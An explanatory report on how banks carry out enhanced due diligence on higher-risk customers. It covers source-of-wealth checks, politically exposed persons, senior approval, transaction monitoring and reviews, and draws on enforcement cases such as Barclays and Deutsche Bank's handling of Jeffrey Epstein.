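Part of Credit Suisse's penalty concerned a separate matter involving accounts that its Singapore branch maintained for certain US customers between November 2017 and October 2023. MAS found that the branch had failed to establish and corroborate these customers' source of wealth, to identify the accounts' beneficial owners, and to obtain the aliases of people who acted for customers. In May 2025, a related company, Credit Suisse Services AG, signed a non-prosecution agreement with the US Department of Justice over the accounts.

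Those three failings make each other worse. If a bank doesn't know who owns an account, it can't know whose wealth to examine, and if it doesn't know the other names a person uses, a search for news about them may miss relevant reports. MAS did not say how much of the S$5.8 million related to these accounts.

In an older British case, Al Rayan Bank had not verified the source of wealth for 96% of customers in a sample of 50 files, or the source of funds for 82%, according to Finance Magnates' *Two-Thirds of FCA's AML Fines Trace Back to Outdated Customer Records*. The bank accepted one customer, a rich Qatari businessman whose money supposedly came from a property portfolio, even though it could not obtain independent evidence that he owned the properties or received income from them.

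### How the checks fail

The simplest failure is taking the customer's explanation at face value. The FSA found that nearly half of the banks it visited in 2010 and 2011 did this, even when the explanation was questionable. Some forms gave the source of the money as "from business" or "money left over from shopping trips to the UK". A quarter of the banks gave up at the first obstacle, for example when a customer said their English wasn't good enough to explain how they had become rich.

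More than a third of the banks relied too heavily on assurances from other parts of their own group. In one email exchange, a compliance officer in London asked about corruption allegations against a customer. The relationship manager abroad replied that he didn't know where the funds came from, but that "they are definitely hers", and the London office asked nothing further.

Other banks collect documents but never test them. In the FSA's review, most major banks paid for outside intelligence reports when something about a customer worried them. Yet a third of all the banks visited failed to analyse the additional information properly or reflect it in their risk assessments. Legal Futures describes the same problem at law firms, which mostly ask the right questions but don't always interpret the answers correctly. This failure is hard to spot from outside because the file is thick and the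 checklist is complete.

A third group of banks notice the contradiction and accept the customer anyway. One bank in the FSA's review commissioned an intelligence report on a prospective customer and read substantive allegations about him, but accepted him because he had not been charged or convicted. More than a quarter of the banks reasoned this way, even when reputable sources had repeated the allegations for years. This argument is especially weak for politically exposed persons, since a corrupt minister may control the prosecutors.

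Finally, a bank may check where a deposit came from but not how the customer became wealthy. In 2011, some banks did not distinguish between the two and recorded "transfer from another account", which explained neither. Others relied on a customer's British investment visa, which showed only that the customer had money in a regulated institution somewhere. Some treated criminal money as clean once its owner had invested it in a legitimate business. Al Rayan had verified source of funds for nine of the 50 customers and source of wealth for two, so for at least seven it had checked only the source of funds.

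Each failure needs a different remedy. If staff accept customers' explanations without evidence, the bank can require evidence. If staff collect evidence without reading it, requiring more documents may make matters worse, because they will have more to read in the same amount of time. If they read it and proceed despite what it shows, the problem is with whoever makes the decision. The Singapore institutions mostly had the second and third problems, so more paperwork alone would probably not have been enough.

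### The burden on honest customers

Banks can check some customers too little and others too much. In August 2023 the FCA wrote to more than 1,000 UK politically exposed persons to ask how banks had treated them, and 65 replied, most of them parliamentarians. Their most common complaints were that banks had made disproportionate requests for information, and had rejected applications or closed accounts with little or no explanation.

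FCA staff read the 40 files and found little sign that checks were routinely excessive. In the one case they judged disproportionate, the bank already knew enough about a long-standing customer's wealth and salary, but it still contacted him several times and then contacted his employer. FCA staff also found that the 15 firms had rejected 34 applications from UK politically exposed persons in a year and ended 21 relationships. Together these were equivalent to about 0.7% of the 8,234 such customers on the firms' books. The figures for relatives and associates were similar. One firm accounted for about two thirds of all the rejections and closures.

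The complaints and the files conflict less than they seem to, because they are biased in opposite directions. People with a grievance were more likely to answer the FCA's letter, so the 65 replies can't show how common bad treatment is. Nearly all the files were for people who still had their accounts, so they would rarely include someone who gave up on an application after repeated requests for documents.

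The reasons that banks give for refusing customers also obscure some of the burden. All 15 firms told the FCA that they would not reject a UK politically exposed person for that status alone, and attributed refusals to concerns about financial crime. The FCA points out that these refusals will have included customers who did not provide the information requested. A politician who couldn't find the papers for a house sale in 1994 may therefore be counted together with one who was hiding a bribe. Customers may not learn the reason either, since one firm said in its standard letter that it wouldn't be able to tell them why it had closed their accounts.

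Much of the unnecessary work came from misclassifying people. Seven of the 15 firms defined politically exposed persons, or their relatives and associates, more widely than the FCA expected. One included officials of international sports bodies, and another routinely included in-laws, cousins and grandparents. Five had inadequate procedures for removing the label after someone left office. UK rules require firms to ask anyone with the label about their source of wealth, so every mistaken label leads to intrusive, unnecessary questions.

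The UK relaxed its law in January 2024. Banks must now start by treating a domestic politically exposed person as lower-risk than a foreign one, and do less enhanced due diligence unless other risk factors are present. They must still establish the person's source of wealth, but for a backbench MP a published salary and other public records may be enough.

The FCA's *The treatment of politically exposed persons for anti-money laundering purposes* (2025) updates its 2017 guidance. The FCA had concluded that the old guidance was generally still appropriate and proposed only minor changes. According to Regulation Tomorrow's summary (2025), these were meant to reflect the new starting point in law, to make clear that non-executive board members of civil service departments are not politically exposed for that reason alone, and to give firms more choice over who approves a relationship. Most of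 the problems in the 2024 review arose because banks had not applied the old guidance well, so the new version will help only if they apply it.

Banks reply that if they fail to ask about a customer who turns out to be a criminal, the regulator may fine them and ban their managers, whereas asking an honest customer for too much may lose them the account and bring a complaint. So a cautious employee will ask for another document. A similar fear underlies the European Banking Federation's worry that supervisors would expect banks to investigate their customers' own clients.

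The regulators' actions give this argument some support. After the 2011 review, the FSA sent two banks to its enforcement division. After the 2024 review, the FCA gave the 15 firms feedback and appointed independent experts to examine a small number of them more closely. It also learned that a few firms in its wider group of 36 had stopped accepting politically exposed persons altogether while they repaired their controls. One would expect a bank to do this when a regulator is already unhappy with it.

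But the incentive to ask for more is less one-sided than banks suggest. In the UK, the Consumer Duty requires firms to act in good faith towards retail customers and avoid causing them foreseeable harm, and the FCA has reminded banks that it applies to these checks. Asking for more also doesn't protect a bank that ignores what it receives. MAS penalised nine institutions for overlooking discrepancies in information and documents they had already collected.

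### What enforcement cases cannot show

Enforcement cases begin with a failure, so they can't measure how often source-of-wealth checks succeed. Suppose one of the ten people convicted in Singapore had first applied to another bank, which asked how he had made his money, didn't believe him and turned him away. The check would have worked, but the refusal would not appear in MAS's list of penalties. The list would also miss any criminal who read the application form and decided not to apply.

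The FCA knows how many politically exposed persons the 15 firms rejected, but not how many of them had criminal money. A bank that refuses many people may be stopping criminals, or it may be refusing widows with poor paperwork. Someone would have to follow up the refused applicants to find out which of them had committed crimes, and banks have neither the powers nor much reason to do that.

The cases that do come to light are hard to judge fairly in hindsight. An odd signature on an old contract is easier to recognise as a warning after the police have made arrests. The employee who first saw it may have had 50 other files that month, several with odd signatures that meant nothing. MAS's criticism is still fair where the discrepancies were significant and nobody followed them up, but it isn't clear from these cases how many honest customers a bank would have to question to uncover one such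 case.

Reviews such as the FSA's in 2011 avoid part of this bias, because the supervisor chooses banks before knowing whether they have failed. But these reviews measure whether staff did the checks, not whether the checks would have exposed a customer who lied. A supervisor could test that by giving several banks the same invented customer file, with a few contradictions hidden in it, and counting how many banks noticed them.

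## Approval by senior management

The law requires senior management to decide whether a bank accepts politically exposed persons and a few other groups as customers, and banks often refer other higher-risk customers to senior management too. The approver decides from a file compiled by staff and rarely adds any evidence. Approval is therefore useful only if the approver judges the evidence differently from those staff or has the power to act on it when they lack that power.

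### Who counts as senior

Approval does not have to come from the board. The European Union's *Scope of application of enhanced due diligence measures* (2024), Article 34 of the Regulation, includes in senior management the members of the management body in its management function (the executives who run the bank). It also includes officers and employees who know enough about the bank's exposure to money laundering and terrorist financing, and are senior enough to take decisions affecting that exposure.

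The UK definition covers any officer or employee with sufficient knowledge of the firm's risk exposure and "sufficient authority" to take decisions affecting it. It adds proliferation financing, the funding of weapons of mass destruction, to the risks they must know about. In practice the two definitions will mostly cover the same people. But the UK definition has no separate category for the management body, so, read literally, it requires a bank's chief executive to understand the risk, whereas under the EU definition a chief executive qualifies by position alone. Neither definition covers an experienced compliance analyst who cannot turn a customer away.

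The FCA's 2025 guidance explains how British firms should apply the senior approval requirement to politically exposed persons. A firm should document who counts as senior management and who holds their delegated authority, and train the staff who take on customers to seek approval from those people. In lower-risk cases, someone less senior may sign off if they have enough authority and the firm documents the decision. For instance, a bank might let a regional manager approve a backbench MP but refer a foreign oil minister's application to the head of private banking.

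The hardest question was the role of the money laundering reporting officer (MLRO), who oversees a firm's controls and decides whether to report suspicions to the authorities. In *Proposed amendments to FG17/6* (2024), the FCA suggested that the MLRO need not be involved if a suitably senior person signed off. Some respondents asked how an MLRO could approve politically exposed persons as customers and still be independent, and wanted a list of job titles that count as senior. The FCA went back to the legal definition instead of providing a list. The final guidance states that the MLRO will be independent of the decisions, but the MLRO must still know which of these customers the firm accepts or rejects.

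This separation makes sense because an MLRO who approved a customer would later have to judge whether that approval had been a mistake. But the MLRO may know more about money laundering than anyone else at the firm. If a firm removes the MLRO from the decision and doesn't replace them with someone else from compliance, it may leave the choice to the managers who most want the business.

### From the file to a decision

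The definitions say who may approve a customer but not how they should go about it. A sensible procedure starts with the relationship manager, who proposes the customer and explains what the customer wants. Compliance staff then check the file and make a written recommendation, and a senior manager or committee decides. The approver needs a summary short enough to read, with the full evidence behind it. It should cover:

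- why the bank rates the customer as higher-risk;
- what the customer will use the account for, and the payments the bank expects to see;
- how much of the customer's wealth the evidence supports, and what remains unexplained;
- any serious allegations, and what staff did to check them;
- how much the bank expects to earn, and which managers would benefit.

The summary for the engineer with €20 million should start with the unexplained €3.5 million. If that appears only on page 60 of an appendix, the approver may sign without learning of it.

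A senior manager's approval also can't make up for a fact that nobody checked. The FCA's *FCA fines Barclays £42 million for poor handling of financial crime risks* (2025) describes how Barclays Bank UK opened an account for WealthTek, a firm that wanted to hold its clients' money there. The bank had not checked the FCA's public register, where a junior employee could have found in minutes that WealthTek had no permission to hold client money.

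The approver can accept the customer, accept with conditions, refuse, or send the file back for more work. Conditions should be specific enough for someone new to the file to follow. Staff can act more reliably on "Ask her to explain any deposit above €250,000 before it arrives, and return the file to the committee if she won't" than on "Monitor closely", because they know what to do and when the approval no longer holds. Someone also has to pass the conditions on to the people who handle the account, including anyone who takes over later.

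An approver who overrules a compliance recommendation to refuse isn't always wrong, but the file should contain the objection in the objector's own words and the approver's reasons for overruling it. If the file says only "concerns discussed and resolved", a later reader can't tell how serious the objection was. In Deutsche Bank's dealings with the Estonian branch of Danske Bank, a senior and experienced compliance officer recommended closing the account, but Deutsche Bank kept it open, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a blog on corporate misconduct.

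Article 34 refers to approval for "establishing or continuing" a relationship and sets no expiry date. An existing customer may therefore need approval for the first time, for example on becoming a minister. A bank has to decide for itself when a customer it has already approved needs approval again. Serious new allegations, a new owner or a very different kind of account should all require new approval, because they change what the approver agreed to. The yearly update that the EU requires for higher-risk customers is a good time to check whether the original reasons for approval still hold.

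### What approval can add

The most obvious benefit of senior approval is that there is a real chance the approver will refuse an applicant. Suppose a bank has 1,000 higher-risk applicants, 50 of whom are bad, meaning they would launder money through their accounts. If the bank accepted everyone, 5% of its new customers would be bad. The table compares approvers who refuse different shares of the good and bad applicants. The figures are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

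| The approver refuses | Bad customers accepted | Good customers accepted | Bad share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 950 | 5.0% |
| 40% of the bad, 5% of the good | 30 | 902.5 | 3.2% |
| 1% of each | 49.5 | 940.5 | 5.0% |
| 40% of each | 30 | 570 | 5.0% |

An approver who refuses 40% of launderers and 5% of honest applicants cuts launderers' share of accepted applicants by about a third. But 30 launderers still get in, and more than two honest applicants are refused for every launderer. An approver who refuses 1% of each group has almost no effect, and a bank that relied on this approval would mostly be adding a delay. Refusing 40% of each group keeps out 20 launderers, but refusing 40% of applicants at random would do the same on average.

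So the number of refusals limits how much good an approver can have done, though it can't prove that the approver has good judgement. If an approver refuses ten of the 1,000 applicants and all ten are bad, the bank still accepts 40 bad customers among 990, or about 4%. No other choice of ten refusals could have made that share lower.

A low refusal rate can also be innocent, because staff who know that the approver rejects weak files will stop sending them, and the approver may then approve nearly everything they receive. To distinguish this from rubber-stamping, a bank would have to count the applications that staff dropped earlier and the files that the approver returned with questions or conditions.

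Approval can also make one person accountable. A manager who must sign a decision has a reason to read the file, particularly where a regulator may punish individuals, as Singapore's did when it banned Blue Ocean Invest's chief executive from the industry. This works only if the record shows who made the decision and what information they had. If a committee keeps no minutes, any member can later claim to have had doubts about the decision.

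The remaining benefit is that senior managers learn what risks the bank is taking. Twenty politically exposed customers from the same small country might each look acceptable to the employee handling the file, while someone who sees all 20 would worry about that country's government falling. But a bank can inform senior managers by sending them a monthly list, without asking for their approval. Knowledge alone is also the weakest of these benefits, because a manager can know about a risk and do nothing.

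### When the approver gains from the business

A senior manager in private banking is often the obvious person to approve a rich client, because the manager has the authority and knows something about the client. But the manager may also have revenue targets that the client would help to meet. If the client turns out to be a criminal, the loss may come years later and fall mostly on the bank. By then the manager may have received a bonus and changed jobs.

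Article 34(5), the EU's rule for higher-risk clients with €50 million or more, requires banks to prevent and manage conflicts of interest between such a client and senior management or compliance staff. For example, a bank would have to act if the approver had invested in the client's company or accepted a week's holiday from the client.

It is less clear whether the duty covers a bonus that depends on the client's fees. The text refers to conflicts "between the customer and" the manager, and here both want the bank to accept the client. The rule's purpose suggests that banks should address such bonuses too. It is also unclear whose assets count. Article 34(5) refers only to the customer's, whereas Article 34(4) separately mentions beneficial owners, so on a literal reading a rich person who banks through several small companies might fall below the €50 million threshold. AMLA must issue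 guidelines by 10 July 2027 on how banks establish whether a customer meets it.

Banks can reduce the conflict by taking the decision away from anyone whose pay depends on the customer, or by requiring a second approval from someone in compliance who can refuse. But an independent approver may still depend on the business for information, which was a serious weakness at Deutsche Bank.

### Barclays and the "elephant deal"

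In 2011 and 2012, Barclays arranged a £1.88 billion investment for several very rich clients who were politically exposed persons. It was the largest such transaction the bank had carried out for individuals. Slater and Jones (2015), in *Barclays fined for lax crime checks in 'deal of century'*, report that those involved called it an "elephant deal". In November 2015 the FCA fined the bank £72,069,400 for lax checks. The FCA did not find that the transaction involved financial crime and did not criticise the clients.

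According to Slater and Jones, the FCA found that several senior managers knew about the transaction and endorsed it. Five people approved part of it. A "select team" that included senior managers both arranged the deal and carried out the checks, so some of the people vetting the clients were also trying to win their business.

These managers knew how big the transaction was, but the bank had not properly established how the clients became rich. *The FCA Barclays fine* (Hamblin, 2015) describes how the clients attributed their wealth to "landholdings, real estate and business and commercial activities", and Barclays checked this with a few printouts of internet searches. It obtained no audited accounts, bank statements or proof of title. It also did not get a full copy of the trust deed, even though the clients had changed the deed at the bank's request and the changes affected who would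 ultimately benefit. Staff explained that they did not want to "irritate" the clients.

Senior approval does not seem to have made the checks at Barclays stricter. The FCA found that the bank applied less due diligence than its policies required for lower-risk customers. Its procedures also called for a referral to a risk committee, but according to Hamblin nobody made one. Senior backing seems to have taken the place of the committee's review. An employee who insisted on the trust deed would have been holding up a deal that the bank's leaders wanted.

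The five partial approvals were no substitute for one person approving the whole, because each approver could assume that somebody else had judged the rest. The FCA found it unclear which senior managers were responsible for overseeing the risks, and according to Slater and Jones it named no individual at fault. The anti-corruption group Transparency International UK (2015) said it would expect a failure on this scale to lead to action against key individuals, possibly including prosecution or a ban from the industry.

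Barclays also kept its due diligence records from staff who later needed them. It stored them on paper instead of on its computer systems, bought a safe for some of them, and agreed to pay the clients up to £37.7 million if it broke confidentiality. Few employees knew the records existed or where to find them, and the FCA found that this damaged the bank's monitoring of the relationship.

The revenue from the transaction was a strong temptation. Barclays earned £52.3 million, and the FCA took all of it and added a penalty of £19.8 million, after a 30% discount for settling early. If the FCA had imposed only the penalty, the bank would have kept more than £30 million of the revenue.

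### Deutsche Bank and Jeffrey Epstein

Barclays' managers approved clients the bank knew too little about, whereas Deutsche Bank's managers knew a good deal about Jeffrey Epstein. He was an American financier who had served 13 months in jail after pleading guilty to prostitution charges, one involving a minor. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order Under New York Banking Law §§ 39 and 44* (2020) describes how he became a Deutsche Bank customer in August 2013 and stayed for more than five years.

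A relationship manager who had handled Epstein's accounts at another bank proposed him as a client. In April 2013 a junior colleague prepared a memorandum for the co-head of the wealth management division in the Americas and the division's chief operating officer. It mentioned Epstein's conviction, his jail term and 17 out-of-court settlements. In a covering email, the relationship manager estimated that Epstein would bring in $2–4 million a year.

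On 5 May the co-head replied by email that he had spoken to the region's head of anti-money-laundering compliance and its general counsel, who chaired the reputational risk committee. He wrote that neither thought the committee needed to review Epstein and that "we can move ahead so long as nothing further is identified". The bank has no other record of those conversations. The committee did not meet, and a compliance officer cleared the relationship based on the email, apparently without speaking to any of the three.

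Staff kept treating the email as general approval. In October 2013, a compliance officer checked the beneficiaries of a new Epstein trust and found that one was an alleged co-conspirator in his earlier offences. This surely counted as something "further", but the bank cleared the alert by citing the email. Epstein, his companies and his associates eventually opened more than 40 accounts. The initial approval thus weakened later checks, because staff who had doubts could point to a decision that someone senior had already made.

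In January 2015, while the bank was opening another account, a compliance officer found new press allegations and a court ruling that might reopen Epstein's case. A more senior colleague replied with a copy of the 2013 email. The officer answered that the email was only a front-office manager's account of what compliance and the general counsel had told him, not an approval by either. The head of compliance had since left the bank, and the facts had changed. The matter then went to the committee.

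This was the best opportunity for a real refusal, but the committee relied on the business for its information. The co-head and the relationship manager visited Epstein at home, asked him about the allegations and were satisfied. The bank kept no record of his answers and knows of no other checks it made at the time. The committee met on 30 January, but there are no minutes, although bank policy required detailed ones. According to an email later that day, the committee was "comfortable with things continuing" and one member had "noted a number of sizable deals recently".

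The committee attached conditions. Staff were to watch for new developments affecting the bank's reputation, and Epstein could trade without compliance approving each transaction first, provided the business had decided that it was not unusual, suspicious, or exceptionally large or novel. Several senior people, including the chief executive for the Americas, received these conditions, but most of the team handling Epstein's accounts did not. A new relationship manager who took over by April 2016 knew that the committee had reviewed Epstein, but nobody told him about the conditions.

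A compliance officer who did receive them took "unusual" to mean unusual *for Epstein*. In March 2017, when an alert flagged payments to a Russian model and a publicity agent, a member of the monitoring team wrote that such activity was normal for this client and therefore not suspicious. On that reading, a customer who behaves suspiciously from the start never triggers a review. The condition would have been much harder to misread if the committee had named the transactions it feared, such as payments to alleged co-conspirators or to young women with no clear reason to receive them.

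The committee looked no more closely at Epstein in its later decisions. When he asked for higher trading limits in July 2015, its chairman consulted other members without a formal meeting, checked that the co-head supported the request, and raised no objection. In 2016 an accountant for him asked to open an account for his charity, and the committee's secretary ordered an outside report on Epstein. The accountant then withdrew the request, telling the bank that Epstein had resigned from the charity, so the bank cancelled the report, even though Epstein was still a customer and the reasons for ordering it still applied.

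Senior managers in wealth management finally reassessed the relationship after the *Miami Herald* published an article in November 2018 about Epstein's plea deal. The bank told him in a letter of 21 December that it would no longer service his accounts. According to Fortune (2026), he had until the end of February 2019 to move his money, but his associates received the first of many extensions the day before that deadline. The second relationship manager also drafted reference letters to two other financial institutions, and wrote in one that he was unaware of any problems with how Epstein had used the accounts.

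## Stated purpose, closer monitoring and more frequent review

A Deutsche Bank employee called Jeffrey Epstein's payments normal for this client, judging them against his earlier payments. A bank has a better standard of comparison if, before opening an account, it asks the customer how they intend to use it.

Three of the enhanced measures depend on each other. The bank uses the customer's stated purpose to forecast normal activity, and monitoring compares actual payments with that forecast. Without a forecast, the bank can look only for payments that would be odd for any customer. Periodic review, a scheduled re-examination of the customer's file and risk rating, updates the forecast and the monitoring. Without it, the bank may still be judging a company with 40 employees by the plans it made when it had four.

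### What the account is for

For every customer, Article 25 of the EU Regulation requires banks to obtain, where necessary, information on the purpose and economic rationale, the estimated amount of activity, the source of funds, their destination, and the customer's business or occupation. If someone opens an account to receive a salary, the answers are obvious, so the bank hardly needs to ask. For a higher-risk customer, the optional measures in Article 34(4) include obtaining more information on the intended relationship and the reasons for transactions.

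The bank should first ask such a customer why they want an account there and in that country. A mining investor from Kazakhstan who wants a private bank in Liechtenstein may distrust the courts at home or have children at school nearby. Some explanations are easy to check later against how he uses the account. If he says he came for investment advice but puts all his money in a current account and sends it on within days, he evidently wanted the account for something else.

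The bank then asks how much money will pass through the account, in how many payments and which currencies, and whether any of it will be cash. It also asks who will pay in and who will receive payments. A company with three large buyers can name them, and the bank can look them up, but a shop can only describe its customers in general terms. The European Banking Federation's objection to AMLA's draft was about how far such questions should go.

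The bank may ask the reason for a particular transaction, in advance or when it happens. "I am buying a house in Porto in May for about €700,000" is a useful answer because the bank can then expect one payment of roughly that size to a Portuguese lawyer. "Personal investments" is less useful because it could describe almost any payment.

Suppose a company in Rotterdam buys used lorries and exports them to Ghana and Senegal. Its bank rates it as higher-risk because its buyers are abroad and used vehicles have no fixed price, which makes it easy to disguise a transfer of criminal money as a sale. The director expects to buy the lorries for about €20,000 each and sell 12 a month at an average of €25,000.

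| What the bank asks | The director's answer | What should prompt a question later |
|---|---|---|
| Why a Dutch account? | The company buys at Dutch and German auctions and ships from Rotterdam | Months with sales but no payments to auction houses or shippers |
| How much will come in? | About €300,000 a month | Receipts well above that, or one payment far above the price of a lorry |
| Who will pay? | Nine named dealers in Ghana and Senegal | Payments from anyone else |
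| Where will the money go? | About €240,000 a month to auction houses, the rest on shipping, wages, rent and profit | Transfers to countries where the company buys nothing |
| Will there be cash? | No | Any cash deposit |

The bank can test some of these answers before accepting the company. If the yard has room for four lorries, the company can sell 12 a month only if each lorry leaves quickly, and the shipping records should show that it does.

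A dishonest customer has an incentive to make the forecast as wide as possible. If the director had said "up to €2 million a month from various African buyers", almost no payment would have looked wrong. The bank should therefore ask how the customer arrived at the figures. Honest customers can also struggle to answer, particularly when the business is new, so the bank can accept a provisional forecast from them and revisit it after three months of real payments.

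The customer doesn't have to keep to the forecast. Companies find new buyers and have good years, so a payment outside the forecast is a reason for the bank to ask about it, but weak evidence of crime on its own.

### Comparing payments with the forecast

Most monitoring starts with software that checks payments against rules and raises an alert when a payment matches one. An analyst reviews the alert and closes it with a reason, asks for more information or passes it to the money laundering reporting officer. Banks decide which of these steps to intensify for a higher-risk customer.

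The simplest change is to lower the amount that triggers an alert, but this quickly increases analysts' workload. In an invented example, a bank's high-risk customers make 100,000 payments a month, of which 1% exceed €50,000 and 6% exceed €10,000. If an analyst spends 20 minutes on each alert, the three rules below require very different amounts of work.

| Rule for high-risk customers | Alerts a month | Analyst hours a month |
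|---|---|---|
| Any payment above €50,000 | 1,000 | 333 |
| Any payment above €10,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Any payment above €10,000 that doesn't fit the customer's forecast | 600 | 200 |

Under the second rule, every sale by the lorry exporter would set off an alert, and analysts would spend most of their time closing those alerts. The third rule takes less work than the original rule, assuming that nine in ten of these payments match what the customer told the bank to expect, and it still catches an unexpected payment of €15,000. A good forecast therefore lets the bank set a low threshold without giving analysts too many alerts to review.

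Under the third rule, though, a launderer who gets an accomplice onto the list of expected buyers can receive money from that person without setting off an alert, so analysts also need to look at a sample of payments that match expectations. Customers can also get around any fixed threshold by splitting payments. Twelve transfers of €9,000 total €108,000, but none reaches €10,000, so a bank should also add up payments over a week or a month.

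A bank can also review the account more often, or check some payments before they go through. Stopping a payment is much more effective than finding it afterwards, when the money may already have passed through several other banks. But checking payments in advance also delays honest customers, so it suits a few defined cases, such as the earlier condition that the engineer explain any deposit above €250,000 before it arrives.

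FATF's list of enhanced measures also includes selecting patterns of transactions for further examination. The bank should choose these patterns based on its concerns about the particular customer. It might look for payments to a minister from companies that win government contracts or, with the lorry exporter, for money that arrives and leaves within two days or strangers paying on a dealer's behalf. A general rule for "unusual activity" would probably catch some of this, but it would also flag the month when the exporter paid its annual insurance.

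Some patterns are visible only to a person who reads the whole statement. Suppose the exporter receives €300,000 for 12 lorries but pays auction houses only €100,000, enough for five. Each payment it receives is an ordinary size and comes from an expected buyer, so none triggers an alert. Someone reading three months of statements could notice that the company seems to have sold seven more lorries than it bought. It may have bought those seven from a private seller or had them in stock, or the sales may be fictitious.

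A bank can require the first payment to come from the customer's own account at a comparable bank. This helps a little with monitoring, because the new bank then knows one account that belongs to the customer, and later transfers from it need less explanation than transfers from an unknown company. The requirement doesn't reveal how the money got into that account.

Monitoring depends on what analysts do with the alerts. Eight of the nine institutions that MAS penalised in the Singapore case had failings in how they reviewed transactions that their systems or staff had flagged. Suppose the lorry exporter receives €175,000 from a company in Dubai that isn't on its list. The director explains that one of the Ghanaian dealers owns the Dubai company and is paying for seven lorries. The amount is right for seven lorries at €25,000 each, but the analyst should still ask for the invoice, the shipping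 documents and some evidence that the dealer owns the company. If they match, the analyst adds the Dubai company to the forecast. If the director can't produce them, the bank has to consider reporting the payment.

If an analyst recorded only "customer provided explanation", the next analyst would have to start again when another €175,000 arrived. Once a bank has reported a customer, the law generally forbids it from telling the customer about the report, so analysts should ask only what they would ask any customer in the same position.

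### Reviews on a date and reviews after an event

Article 26 of the EU Regulation requires banks to update customer information at least once a year for higher-risk customers and at least every five years for everyone else. A bank may decide that a particular customer needs a review more often, such as every three months.

The limits apply to updating documents and information, which needn't mean repeating the original investigation. The facts of the engineer's sale of her company six years ago will not change, so if the bank corroborated them well the first time, the reviewer doesn't need to check them again. Her address, her business interests, whether she holds public office, and what she uses the account for may have changed.

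Article 26 also requires a review, however recent the last one was, when a customer's relevant circumstances change or the bank learns a relevant fact about them. For example, a company may get a new owner, or a customer may become a government minister. Several alerts in a short time, or a newspaper report of an arrest, should also prompt a review.

AMLA's final standard gives more detail on two of these events. Díaz Santos (2026), in *The End of the Onboarding Snapshot*, reports that it requires banks to recheck "without delay" whether someone is politically exposed when information about them changes. Banks must also screen customers against sanctions lists at the start, whenever the lists or the customer's data change, and regularly in between.

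A customer's risk can also change without the customer doing anything. In October 2026, as Díaz Santos notes, FATF took Monaco and three other countries off its grey list of countries under increased monitoring. An EU bank can't relax its treatment of customers from Monaco on that basis alone, because it has to follow the European Commission's own list, which included Monaco in January. In the UK, amended regulations in force since June 2026 tie compulsory enhanced due diligence to FATF's shorter list of countries against which it calls for action. According to Díaz Santos, a country's place on the grey list used to make these checks compulsory. Enhanced checks on some British banks' customers therefore stopped being automatic on a single day, and the banks had to decide which of those customers were still higher-risk for other reasons.

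Díaz Santos argues that events, instead of fixed dates, increasingly prompt due diligence reviews. He works for ThetaRay, which sells monitoring software, and the argument favors its products. It is also partly right, because a bank that reviews a customer every March could take nearly a year to notice that he sold his company to a stranger in April.

But a trigger works only if the bank can see the event. The lorry exporter could acquire a silent partner, or its director could start a second company that uses another bank, without affecting the payments this bank handles. A yearly conversation with the director gives the bank a chance to find out. The EU has kept fixed time limits for routine updates and also requires reviews after events, which seems sensible for high-risk customers. For the other 98% or so of customers, most scheduled reviews will find only minor changes, such as a new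 phone number.

Reviewers can also do harm if they adjust the forecast to match whatever the customer has been doing. Suppose the exporter told the bank to expect €300,000 a month and has been receiving €900,000. A reviewer in a hurry may enter €900,000 as the new forecast. The alerts then stop, although nobody has found out where the extra €600,000 comes from. This repeats the mistake the bank made with Epstein, but through a form. The reviewer should first ask the exporter for the reason, and should make the higher figure the standard for later payments only if the reason is a good one, such as a contract to supply a Ghanaian bus company.

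If the explanation changes the bank's view of the risk, the review should lead to a new rating, and perhaps to a new decision by senior management. The reviewer also has to pass the revised forecast to whoever sets the alert rules, or the monitoring software will keep using the old one.

At a public hearing in March 2026, AMLA indicated that it does not expect EU banks to have updated every existing file by July 2027, when the Regulation takes effect, according to Mondaq's *AMLR ahead AMLA holds first public hearings on draft RTS*. Banks should start with high-risk customers and then update the others within the applicable time limit. Under the final standard, banks are likewise to update existing customers' files on a risk-sensitive basis.

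### What the United States proposes to change

US law sets no one-year or five-year limit. Banks there update customer information according to risk, often because monitoring has found something. However, the customer due diligence rule that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) adopted in 2016 did require banks to repeat one check automatically. A bank had to identify and verify a company's beneficial owners every time the company opened another account, though a company that kept a single account for ten years might never go through the check again.

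FinCEN lifted that requirement by an order of 13 February 2026, which NCUA's *FinCEN Order Amends Requirement to Identify and Verify Beneficial Owners* (2026) summarises for credit unions. On 17 November it proposed to make the change permanent. Díaz Santos quotes the Treasury's fact sheet on when a bank would have to identify a company's owners:

- when the company first opens an account;
- when the bank learns facts that would reasonably cast doubt on the information it holds;
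- as needed under the bank's own risk-based procedures for continuing due diligence.

The February order also lets a bank rely on the ownership information it already has if the customer confirms that it is still accurate. The customer can confirm this orally or in writing, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FinCEN Issues Exceptive Relief to Streamline Beneficial Ownership Requirements*.

The proposal would also explicitly confirm that banks may ask about owners' immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors justify it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Banks could no longer accept an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number. The tax authority issues these taxpayer numbers to people who can't get a Social Security number. Both changes carry out Executive Order 14406,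 in which President Trump linked unlawful immigration to financial crime. According to Díaz Santos, the proposal would also let banks use third-party sources for ownership information.

WilmerHale welcomes the end of repeated collection, which it considers burdensome and of little value. It describes the immigration provisions as more politically controversial and advises banks to be careful with them. Congress, state authorities or a later administration may examine why a bank asked for this information and whether it helped immigration enforcement. The February order already applies, but the rest is not final, and comments are due by 19 January 2027.

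The Treasury says the proposal would strengthen due diligence while reducing unnecessary burden, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). Travis Hill, chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many US banks, similarly argued that flexibility to concentrate on the greatest threats would make the requirements more effective (FDIC, 2026).

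That is plausible for a bakery that opens a second savings account, but more doubtful for a higher-risk company, because a change of owner rarely shows up in its payments. Under the old rule, the bank would at least have learned of the change if the company opened another account and answered truthfully. Under the new one, the bank has to find out some other way, and asking the company to confirm its old answers won't expose an owner who wants to stay hidden. A careful bank can use the third item on the list to set its own review dates for high-risk companies, and can check a register or a recent shareholder document instead of accepting a confirmation by telephone.

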